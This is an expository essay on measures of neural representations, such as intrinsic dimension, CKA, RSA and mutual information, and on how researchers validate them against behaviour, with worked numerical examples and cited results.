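# Validating geometric and statistical measures of neural representations against behaviour

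## The measures, and what it means to validate one

A neural network, artificial or biological, turns each input into a pattern of activity spread over many neurons. Nobody can read these patterns by eye, because even one layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of neurons whose activity changes with every word. Researchers therefore summarise the activity with numbers. Some measure how many directions the activity varies in, and others measure how closely it resembles another network's activity or how much it reveals about a label such as "cat". Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience use mostly the same measures, and papers in both fields use them to explain why a system performs well or badly. Whether the measures can support these explanations is an empirical question, which researchers have addressed in a scattered literature of proofs, synthetic tests, benchmarks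 and experiments.

Suppose a researcher reports that one layer of a language model has an intrinsic dimension of 12. The layer has 768 neurons, so its activity could in principle vary in 768 independent ways, but the researcher claims that it varies in about 12. The figure is realistic. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives intrinsic dimensions between 5 and 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 neurons per layer, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives peak values of about 19 to 22 for six models. But we cannot tell from the definition of intrinsic dimension whether a value of 12 rather than 24 should mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, makes different ones, or learns a new task from fewer examples. The researcher needs a further claim that links the dimension to something observable, and then a test of that claim.

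### Representations as matrices

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as a matrix $R$ with one row for each of $N$ inputs and one column for each of $D$ neurons. Row $i$ holds the pattern of activity that input $i$ evokes, and column $j$ holds the activity of neuron $j$ across all inputs. In a language model, researchers must also choose which token (word or word fragment) to record. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) ran 10,000 text sequences through each model, kept the activity at the last token, and repeated this on five separate sets of sequences.

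Every measure below is a function of $R$, so the choice of inputs is part of the measurement. A layer's dimension of 12, for example, is specific to those 10,000 sequences.

A small example illustrates most of the definitions. Four inputs drive two neurons, and the four rows of $R$ are $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which are the corners of a square. A second network is identical except that its first neuron responds ten times as strongly, which stretches the square into a long, thin rectangle.

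### Complexity of one representation

The participation ratio counts the directions that carry most of the variance. One computes the covariance matrix of the neurons, takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ (the variance along each principal direction) and forms

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

With eigenvalues 4, 4, 1 and 1, the numerator is $10^2 = 100$ and the denominator is $16+16+1+1 = 34$, so the participation ratio is about 2.9. The formula counts the four directions, two of them weak, as roughly three. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly $D$. Adding one tiny eigenvalue hardly changes the ratio but raises the rank of the matrix by one. The participation ratio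 is 2 for the square. For the rectangle, where one variance is 100 times the other, it drops to 1.02, although both neurons still do what they did before.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on an activation manifold, a curved surface of low dimension inside the space of all possible patterns. It assumes that the rows of $R$ lie near such a surface. The most common estimator in this literature is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, TwoNN finds the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours and keeps only their ratio, $\mu = r_2/r_1$.

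Why should that ratio know anything about dimension? The volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions grows as $r^d$. In a high-dimensional space a small increase in radius therefore takes in a great deal of new volume, and the second neighbour turns up soon after the first. If the points have roughly constant density out to the second neighbour, the density cancels from the calculation and the ratios follow

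$$P(\mu \le m) = 1 - m^{-d}, \qquad m \ge 1.$$

The median ratio is then $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 on a two-dimensional surface and 1.06 on a twelve-dimensional one. A reported dimension of 12 therefore means that a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 6 per cent farther away than its nearest.

To get from the ratios to $d$, Facco and colleagues plot $-\log(1-F(\mu))$ against $\log \mu$, where $F$ is the observed cumulative distribution. In theory the points fall on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$, and they discard the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can swing the fit. Mechanistic Validity's *E07 — Intrinsic Dimension*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards for studying the insides of models, gives the maximum-likelihood version:

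$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \mu_i}.$$

If four points have ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 1.3, the natural logarithms of those ratios add up to 1.54, and the estimated dimension is $4/1.54$, or about 2.6. Four points are far too few for a serious estimate. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) presents a later estimator called Gride, which uses ratios of distances to farther neighbours. This makes it less sensitive to noise and lets an analyst follow the dimension from fine scales to coarse ones.

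An estimate of dimension depends on the scale at which it is made. Facco and colleagues give the example of a large molecule with $N$ atoms, whose configurations strictly have $3N$ dimensions. Most of those directions are so stiff that the molecule barely moves along them, and the useful number is the count of "soft" directions. A dense enough sample would reveal the stiff directions too, and the estimate would rise towards $3N$, so the analyst has to decide how much movement counts.

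The participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension can also be arbitrarily far apart on the same data. Consider a closed curve with coordinates $\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t$ and so on up to $\cos 25t, \sin 25t$. It is a bent piece of string, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. Its variance is spread evenly over 50 uncorrelated axes, so its participation ratio is 50. Chun and colleagues mark this difference by speaking of local and global dimensionality, and papers that simply write "dimensionality" leave the reader to work out which one they mean. (Manifold capacity, the largest number of object manifolds per neuron that a linear readout can still separate under random labels, differs from both in that performance is part of its definition.)

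### Similarity of two representations

There is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one network to correspond to neuron 17 in another, so subtracting one network's matrix from the other's is meaningless. Each similarity measure deals with this by being *invariant* to certain transformations, which means that applying one of them to either representation leaves the score unchanged.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the most permissive of the common choices. An analyst looks for the weighted sum of columns of $R$ and the weighted sum of columns of $R'$ that correlate most strongly,

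$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,w'} \operatorname{corr}(Rw,\; R'w'),$$

then for the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on, and averages the resulting correlations. Since the weights are free, any invertible linear remixing of the neurons leaves the result untouched.

The Procrustes distance permits only rotations and reflections. One turns the first cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the second and reports what is left over,

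$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Zero means a perfect match.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues brought into neuroscience, compares two networks without matching their neurons. For each network, it computes the dissimilarity between the responses to every pair of $N$ inputs, which gives a table of $N(N-1)/2$ numbers, and then it correlates the two tables. The original version uses correlation to measure the similarity of two response patterns and rank correlation to compare the tables. Both choices can be changed, and they determine which transformations of a representation leave the result unchanged. Rotating a representation doesn't change Euclidean distances, but it can change correlations across neurons, because a correlation subtracts the mean over neurons and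 a rotation can alter that mean.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also works on tables of pairs. In its linear form one subtracts each neuron's mean, computes all inner products between inputs, $S = RR^\top$ and $S' = R'R'^\top$, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two tables as if each were one long vector:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(SS')}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(SS)\,\operatorname{tr}(S'S')}}.$$

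Mutual $k$-nearest neighbours compares two representations by each input's nearest neighbours, ignoring the exact distances. For each input, it counts the neighbours that are among the $k$ nearest in both representations and divides by $k$. The score is the average over all inputs. Klabunde and colleagues describe a similar measure, the Jaccard version, which divides by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets instead. For an input with six shared neighbours and $k=10$, the mutual score is 0.60 and the Jaccard score is $6/14$, or 0.43. Two unrelated representations of $N$ inputs would share $k/(N-1)$ of their neighbours on average, so with 1,001 inputs and $k=10$ the chance level of the mutual score is 0.01.

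The square and the rectangle show how much hangs on the choice. Here is each measure's verdict on the same pair:

| Measure | Transformations that leave the score unchanged | Square against rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map; shifts | 1.00 (identical) |
| Mutual $k$-nearest neighbours, $k=2$, Euclidean | Rotations, reflections, shifts, uniform scaling; any warping that preserves the neighbour lists | 1.00 (chance level 0.67) |
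| RSA, Euclidean distances, rank correlation | Rotations, reflections, shifts, uniform scaling | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections, shifts, uniform scaling | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotations and reflections | 18 (0 would be identical) |

The scores are all calculated correctly, but they differ because "similar" is underspecified, and mathematics about the matrices cannot settle what it should mean. Klabunde and colleagues recount a dispute on this point. Raghu and colleagues argued for invariance to every invertible linear map, since the next layer could undo any such map and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is not invariant to linear maps, and that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, this invariance makes all full-rank representations equivalent. The reply seems right, but it addresses what CCA cannot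 distinguish more than whether CKA distinguishes the right things. Both sides appeal to something outside the representation, either what a later layer could read or how the network learns.

### Statistical dependence

The measures in this family relate the representation to a second variable, usually the label $s$. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about $s$ that comes from seeing the representation $r$:

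$$I(s;r) = H(s) - H(s \mid r), \qquad H(s) = -\sum_i p(s_i)\log p(s_i).$$

$H$ is the entropy, in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and $H(s \mid r)$ is the average entropy that remains once $r$ is known. Suppose we label each point of the square by whether the first neuron's response is positive. The two labels are equally likely, so $H(s)$ is 1 bit. The representation determines the label, so $H(s \mid r)$ is 0 and $I(s;r)$ is also 1 bit.

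Estimating this from real activations is hard, because it requires whole probability distributions over spaces with hundreds of axes. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) needs only pairwise comparisons. Let $S$ hold the similarities between inputs according to the activations and $L$ the similarities according to the labels, and let $C$ be the matrix that subtracts means. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S\,C\,L\,C)}{(N-1)^2}.$$

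(The numerator of CKA is the same quantity with a second representation in place of the labels, up to that constant factor.)

For the label just described, with inner products as similarities, HSIC is $16/9$, or about 1.78. If the label instead indicates whether the two neurons have the same sign, mutual information is still 1 bit, because the two neurons together determine the label. But HSIC with inner products is exactly 0, and no linear readout (a weighted sum of the two neurons) can recover the label. HSIC is positive again with a Gaussian kernel, for which similarity falls off smoothly with distance. Whether HSIC detects a dependence therefore depends on the kernel, and a representation can contain all the information about a label in a form that a downstream layer with only linear weights cannot use.

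### What counts as behaviour

Behaviour here means whatever an observer can record without opening the system up. Accuracy is the coarsest measure of it. Two classifiers that each get 90 per cent of 1,000 images right may fail on the same 100 images or on entirely different ones, so they may disagree on as many as 200 images despite having equal accuracy. Comparing their errors image by image reveals this difference. Output probabilities provide still more detail. Klabunde and colleagues distinguish *hard predictions*, the class that a model ranks first, from *soft predictions*, the score it assigns to every class. Two models can agree on every hard prediction while one gives its top class 51 per cent and the other 99. For people and animals, the record consists of choices, errors and reaction times.

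A measure may correlate with behaviour at one level of detail but not another, so a finding that CKA "predicts behaviour" is incomplete without the specific behaviour and inputs tested. Klabunde and colleagues warn in particular about easy inputs, on which nearly all competent models agree. High agreement on these inputs is weak evidence that the models would agree on unusual ones.

### Sensitive, specific, invariant, functional

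Neuroscientists have argued for decades about what it takes to show that activity in a brain area represents a feature of the world. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence into four relations. In their example, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The feature of interest $s$ is ripeness, $n$ is other features such as colour, $r$ is the neural response and $b$ is the decision.

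The response is *sensitive* to ripeness if it carries information about ripeness, and the degree of sensitivity is $I(s;r)/H(s)$, the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. It is *specific* to ripeness if ripeness accounts for most of its variation, $I(s;r)/H(r)$. It is *invariant* to colour if colour explains none of the variation that remains once ripeness is fixed:

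$$\text{invariance} = 1 - \frac{I(n;r \mid s)}{H(r \mid s)}.$$

These measures all range from 0 to 1, and they can easily differ for the same representation. In the square, let $s$ be the sign of the first neuron and $n$ the sign of the second. Sensitivity to $s$ is 1 and invariance to $n$ is 0. Specificity is one half, because only 1 of the response's 2 bits of entropy concerns $s$.

A response is *functional* in a causal sense if later processes use it to get their information about $s$. No information-theoretic quantity can establish this. Pohl and colleagues illustrate why with a brain area that receives only spillover activity from the area that drives the decision. The spillover carries information about ripeness and correlates with the decision to eat, but the decision would be the same without it. Experimenters can get better evidence by showing the same apple many times and checking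 whether random fluctuations in the response predict the choice, though an unrecorded area might still drive both. Strong evidence comes from changing $r$ directly while the stimulus stays the same. When Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion, monkeys' reports of the motion they saw shifted towards that direction.

Many of the measures above fit this scheme. Decoder accuracy gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, since a linear decoder misses anything like the same-sign label. The dissimilarity tables in RSA provide evidence about sensitivity and invariance but little about specificity, because researchers usually average over repeated presentations before building the tables, which removes most of the variation that the stimulus does not explain. Pohl and colleagues caution that all of these assessments depend on which other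 features the experiment includes. For example, if all the ripe apples are red, a response to colour can be mistaken for a response to ripeness.

The participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension are harder to classify, and difficult to validate, largely because each is a function of $r$ alone, not of $s$, $n$ or $b$.

### Three questions, and the missing criterion

"Is this measure valid?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

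- *Is the number estimated correctly?* If the layer really has 12 dimensions, does TwoNN return 12? Data with a known answer can settle this, and sometimes a proof can. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in almost any standard network, whereas published estimates routinely rise over the early layers.
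- *Does the number go with behaviour?* Across models, layers or inputs, do low values accompany high accuracy, or similar scores accompany similar errors?
- *Does changing the number change behaviour?* If someone trains or edits the network so that the dimension falls from 24 to 12, does the output change, and in the predicted way?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. A badly biased estimate may still correlate well with accuracy, in which case the estimator is responding to something interesting, but "dimension" is a misleading name for it. An exact estimate may correlate with nothing, and a correlation may vanish under intervention, as the spillover example suggests. The causal question is also hard to test because nobody can alter a layer's dimension and nothing else. For example, deleting twelve directions also deletes whatever information lay along them.

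Psychologists faced the same problem much earlier with traits such as anxiety and intelligence, which no one can observe directly. A school entrance exam is meant to predict something definite, so it can be checked against an outside criterion, such as students' grades a year later. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), asked what to do when no criterion is good enough to define the thing one wants to measure. They proposed predicting how the trait, or *construct*, relates to other things, and testing those predictions. They called this web of relations the "nomological network". *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies the idea to benchmarks for language models, defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes *criterion* evidence, which is a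 correlation with an external standard; *convergent* evidence, which is a correlation with measures of related things; and *discriminant* evidence, which is the absence of a correlation with measures of unrelated things. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) makes the general point that validating a measure takes empirical work and cannot be done by definition.

Researchers tend to skip the discriminant half, but a measure can fail on it. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M6 — Construct Coverage*, researchers should state the gap between what an instrument nominally measures and what it actually measures. One of its examples is interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers swap part of a network's activity on one input into its processing of another, and the score measures how well the resulting output matches the one that a hypothesised internal variable predicts. If they allow an unrestricted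 non-linear map between the variable and the activity, the score can come close to 1 on networks with random weights, in which case it measures the flexibility of the map.

Measures of similarity and dependence can be checked, at least partly, against something outside the measure. If two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer (unless the final classification step accounts for all of the difference), and Klabunde and colleagues note that one can test a similarity measure against this. The converse fails, because networks with dissimilar representations may behave alike. For mutual information, the label is the outside reference. For complexity, it is hard to name one. Candidates include accuracy, task difficulty, the number of examples needed to learn something new and the number of independent factors in the inputs, but these are different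 things, and nobody has shown that "complexity" should follow one of them over the others. Even in mathematics, intrinsic dimension has no consensus definition, according to *Lizard Brain*, an article on the geometry of multi-dimensional data.

It is also unclear which sign to predict. Higher dimension can help, do nothing or hurt, depending on what the extra directions contain, which the participation ratio does not measure. If the square gains a third neuron that fires at $+1$ when the first two agree and at $-1$ when they differ, the participation ratio rises from 2 to 3, and a linear readout can recover the same-sign label, which it could not do before. If that neuron instead fires at random with the same variance, the participation ratio over many presentations is again 3, but the readout gains nothing. Chun and colleagues cite work in which dimensionality *falls* from stage to stage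 in visual cortex and in image networks, and the fall makes categories easier to separate.

A defender of a complexity measure can make several connected predictions in advance. The measure should rise when an experimenter adds independent factors to synthetic inputs, and it should stay the same when only the number of recorded samples changes. Different procedures for estimating it should also agree. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) treats systematic disagreement between admissible procedures as a failure of measurement rather than as noise. The bent string has a dimension of 1 by TwoNN and 50 by the participation ratio, so by that standard either one formula is wrong or "dimension" names two different properties. The second is surely correct, so evidence for the participation ratio does not carry over to TwoNN.

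## Why the same behaviour can come from different representations

The square and the rectangle from the previous section can be the hidden layers of two networks that behave identically. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the activities of two hidden units, uncorrelated and each with variance 1, and let the output be $y = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$. Now multiply the weights coming into the first unit by 10, which makes its activity $10h_1$, and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The new output is

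$$y' = \frac{w_1}{10}\,(10h_1) + w_2h_2 = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 = y.$$

Suppose the outgoing weights are 3 and 2, and an input evokes the pattern $(1,-1)$. The output is $3-2=1$. Multiplying the first unit's activity by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output at $0.3\times 10-2=1$. The output is unchanged for every other input too, so no behavioural test can distinguish the two networks. The same rescaling works with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

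The measures, however, move a long way. The participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.02, as it did between the square and the rectangle. The variances were 1 and 1 and are now 100 and 1, so linear CKA between the old layer and the new one is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1\cdot 100 + 1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\;\sqrt{100^2+1^2}} \approx 0.71.$$

CCA stays at 1 because rescaling a unit is an invertible linear map, and mutual information with any label does not change. HSIC with inner products rises from 1.78 to 178 for the label given by the sign of the first unit. The CKA of 0.71 is close to the lowest value that stretching one of two units can produce, but CKA can fall much further in a larger layer. In a layer of 768 uncorrelated units with equal variance, multiplying one unit's activity by 100 reduces the participation ratio from 768 to about 1.2 and CKA to about 0.04.

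A change to a representation can be large and uneven and still preserve the output. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks unlearn what they have learned, defends CKA only against smaller or simpler changes. It argues that the score ignores a uniform rescaling of all features and barely moves under mild uneven stretching. This is correct, and stretching one of the two units by 10 per cent gives a CKA of 0.996.

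CCA passes this test but fails another. If each network gains a third unit whose outgoing weight is zero, and the two new units carry unrelated noise, the outputs remain identical but mean CCA drops to 0.67.

Identical representations can also produce different behaviour. Suppose two networks have the same hidden layer, which maps four inputs to the corners of a square, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Every similarity measure returns its best possible score because the two response matrices are identical. But if one network has readout weights $(1,0)$ and the other has $(0,1)$, the first outputs $1, 1, -1, -1$ and the second outputs $1, -1, 1, -1$, which are uncorrelated.

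### How much freedom a solved task leaves

Larger networks have the same freedom as these examples with two or three units. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out its full extent for linear networks with one hidden layer. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are incoming and outgoing weights that solve a task, then for any invertible matrix $Q$ the weights $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$ solve it too, and the hidden pattern changes from $h$ to $Qh$. (The rescaling above is the case where $Q$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1.) Input directions that don't matter for the task add more freedom, because the first layer can pass them on and the second can cancel them. The hidden representations can therefore have almost any geometry. To demonstrate this, Braun and colleagues chose weights that perfectly solve a task about items in a hierarchy while the hidden representations form the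 shape of an elephant.

They did something similar to a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. They adjusted its activity on 1,024 training images until the points resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. The output probabilities could still change. But they also tried edits that preserve the output exactly, such as rescaling units, duplicating them and adding unused ones. These edits were enough to produce a table of similarities between inputs that no longer reflected the task.

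Braun and colleagues took linear networks on random walks through their exact solutions and compared the hidden layers along the way. How well one layer predicted another by linear regression depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. RSA scores between networks with the flexible kinds of solution rose and fell while the behaviour of both networks stayed constant.

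### When outputs are almost equal

The rescaled networks have exactly the same outputs, whereas two separately trained networks have at best similar ones. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked what one can infer about representations in that case. They considered models that assign a probability to each label $y$ given an input $x$ by

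$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)},$$

where the *embedding* $f(x)$ is the last hidden representation of the input and the *unembedding* $g(y)$ is a vector for the label. GPT-style language models belong to this family, with the next token as the label, and so do ordinary image classifiers.

By an earlier theorem, if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their embeddings and unembeddings span the whole space, then their last-layer embeddings can differ only by an invertible linear map, as in the rescaling example.

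One would hope that nearly equal outputs give nearly linear relations. They don't, at least if "nearly equal" means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the gap between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

averaged over inputs. The counterexample is easy to picture. Place the label vectors around a circle, with the inputs of each class clustered near their own label's vector. In a second model, shuffle the order of the labels around the circle and move each cluster along with its label. Every input is still closest to the right label, but no linear map undoes the shuffle. Now lengthen all the label vectors. Both models grow more confident in the same top label, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, while the embeddings stay put. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening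 the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, and mean CCA between the embeddings never rose above 0.001. CCA was the measure that survived the rescaling.

The divergence stays small despite the shuffle because it weights each label by its probability. Suppose two classifiers are both almost certain that a picture shows a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of $10^{-4}$ and "truck" $10^{-8}$, and the other has these reversed. Their probabilities for each of these two labels differ by a factor of 10,000, but the divergence between the classifiers is about 0.0009.

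Nielsen and colleagues therefore built a distance that counts improbable labels as heavily as probable ones. Its main term is

$$\max_y\ \operatorname{sd}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi_p(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right],$$

where $\operatorname{sd}_x$ is the standard deviation across inputs and $\psi_p(y)$ is the standard deviation of the log-odds of $y$ against a fixed reference label. (The full distance also includes the same comparison with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged, and some smaller terms.) Under this log-likelihood variance distance, the implication returns. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the embeddings have $M$ dimensions, then a measure of dissimilarity between the representations, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$. In the shuffled models the distance stays at about 1.32 however small the divergence becomes.

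The bound is weak in practice. With 768 dimensions, it is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.00065, and the image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, never came close enough for it to apply. It also covers only the last layer, since nobody has comparable results for earlier layers. I think the useful lesson is that a model's behaviour does constrain its last layer, but only if "behaviour" includes the log-probabilities of answers the model would almost never give, which few behavioural tests record.

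Trained models can also arrange the same classes differently while performing about equally well. Two of the paper's CIFAR-10 classifiers, both with two-dimensional embeddings, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while the other placed them between automobiles and horses, and the mean CCA between the two models was 0.55. However, the KL divergence was about 1.1 in either direction, which isn't small. The pair is therefore good evidence that models with similar performance can have different geometry, but weaker evidence that models with nearly identical outputs can. Squeezing ten classes into two dimensions may also encourage this sort of rearrangement.

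### What takes up the variance

Even when a network has learned everything it should, measures of its representations may capture only part of what it has learned. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that assigns two independent labels to the same binary inputs, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network predicts both labels perfectly on unseen inputs, and it reads both out of the same hidden layer by the same kind of linear step. Yet the easy label explains over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer, and the hard label only around 5 per cent.

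Many standard analyses treat the directions with the most variance as the most important. In principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, the leading components separate the inputs cleanly by the easy label but reveal little about the hard one. Regression on the activity has the same bias. Linear CKA makes the imbalance worse, because a direction that two networks share contributes in proportion to the product of its variances in each. If one direction has ten times the variance of another in both networks, it contributes a hundred times as much.

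RSA scores a network that computes both an easy and a hard label as very similar to one that computes only the easy label, and very different from one that computes only the hard label. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks that had each learned several hard labels looked less similar to one another than to networks that had learned only easy labels from the same inputs. Someone using RSA to choose a model of the hard-task networks would therefore pick one that cannot do the hard task.

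Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early keep a large share of the variance. This is part of the reason easy features account for more variance than hard ones, and training the network on the hard label first narrows the gap. The rest of the gap arises because a nonlinear function can be computed in different ways. For example, a network can draw the boundaries for exclusive-or (such as the same-sign label in the previous section) in several ways. Each discards different information, so no transformation of one resulting representation completely recovers another. The bias towards easy features also appears in transformers and convolutional networks, and it generally persists under different optimisers.

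Giving every direction equal weight to fix this would amplify a lot of noise, because the network has only two outputs, so all but two directions in its last hidden layer are irrelevant to what it does. The word "bias" could also seem unfair, since the easy feature is real and the network does use it. Lampinen and colleagues accept this, but object to the inferences. The two-label network really is similar to the easy-label network, but the similarity covers only part of what the two-label network does.

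Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting them, is an extreme case. Someone encrypts a set of numbers and sends them to a server, which performs a calculation on the encrypted values and returns an encrypted answer that decrypts to the right result. Each intermediate state would also decrypt to the corresponding step of the ordinary calculation, but without the key, a linear probe could read nothing from those states. (The opposite case, information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use, occurs in language models, and detecting it takes interventions.) Nobody thinks that brains or language models work this way, and the method is too slow for many practical purposes. But it shows that, in general, researchers can't conclude that a system performs no computation because they found no structure in its representations.

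### Similar scores from different features

A high similarity score can also result from the choice of inputs. RSA compares the distances between responses, so two systems that respond to different features will match whenever inputs that are close together on one feature are also close together on the other. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of one system that responds only to how shiny objects are and another that responds only to their shape. If both are shown glossy balloons, light bulbs and dogs, their tables of distances will agree, because balloons and bulbs are alike in both shininess and shape, and dogs differ from them in both.

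They then engineered such a coincidence. They trained one image classifier normally on CIFAR-10. For a second, they added a single pixel to every training image, in a position that indicated the class, and chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between classes in the normal network. The second classifier relied entirely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. But on images that contained the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network approached the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the distances between pixel positions didn't match those between classes.

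The same method worked with recordings from monkeys. A network that relied entirely on a small patch matched activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, as closely as a network trained in the ordinary way on natural images did.

In a further study, Dujmović and colleagues addressed the objection that natural images don't contain pixels arranged to match neural data. They placed the pixels using only the category hierarchy of a popular image set, with animate things near one another, faces near other faces and so on, and didn't consult any neural data. The resulting network correlated with human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normal network did, and random placement gave a significantly lower correlation. Coincidences of this kind are plausible in real image sets, since dogs and cats, for example, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture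 all at once, but nobody has shown that they explain any particular published result. A simple safeguard is to change the inputs, since the pixel-reading networks had low RSA scores on images without the pixel.

CKA has a related weakness, which Davari and colleagues (2022) exploited in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, they took two identical representations and moved a single input's pattern in one copy. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as separable as before. This happens because a point that is far enough away dominates the table of inner products, so CKA compares one outlier with everything else. For 1,000 inputs spread evenly over 768 directions, moving one of them far enough takes linear CKA from 1 to about 0.03. Davari and colleagues also chose CKA values in advance and altered several layers of a network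 until it produced them, with its behaviour almost unaffected. Measuring how often CKA misleads for unaltered networks requires benchmarks.

### What training may rule out

Most of these results concern weights that *could* exist, but training may not produce the strange ones. There has been evidence for years that trained networks end up with similar representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found that CKA between matching layers approached 1 as the layers grew wider. Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks had more similar outputs and representations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such convergence has two possible explanations. The deflationary one is that all the networks learn the same easy features, which then dominate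 the score. The optimistic one is that learning and efficient computation limit which representations a network can end up with.

Noise in the weights is one source of narrowing. Suppose the first of the two units has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and an input of variance 1. Random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each weight then adds about $\sigma^2$ to the output error, or $2\sigma^2$ in total. After the rescaling, the unit's activity is ten times larger, so the noise in its outgoing weight contributes $100\sigma^2$. The two networks therefore behave identically only when their weights are exact.

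Braun and colleagues prove that, in their linear networks, the solutions that tolerate weight noise best have the smallest total of squared hidden activity and squared outgoing weights. For these solutions, the training data determine the table of inner products between hidden responses to different inputs. Robustness to input noise and good generalisation do not determine this table. In their digit classifiers, rescaled networks and networks with added unused or duplicate units lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals, though duplicate units caused a smaller loss because their noise partly averages out. Penalising large weights should have a similar effect to weight noise. But minimising the squared weights and minimising the squared activity lead to *different* unique tables, so two networks that solve the same task, each satisfying one of these criteria, need not get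 a perfect RSA score when compared.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed informally that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task should resemble each other. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn this idea into theorems. They call two layers *weakly* aligned if a linear map plus a shift turns one into the other, and *strongly* aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale.

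Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned both just before a layer of ReLUs and at the next layer. A ReLU puts a bend in the network's response at the point where its input crosses zero. Linear maps and shifts can neither remove a bend nor create one, so the bends in the two networks must coincide, and each unit that produces a bend must have a partner. The fraction of matched units is then at least

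$$\frac{m}{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of nonlinear units with which any network of that architecture can solve the task to the required accuracy. This $m$ is their definition of difficulty. If a task needs 600 of a layer's 768 units, at least 78 per cent of them must match. If it needs 40, the guarantee covers 5 per cent.

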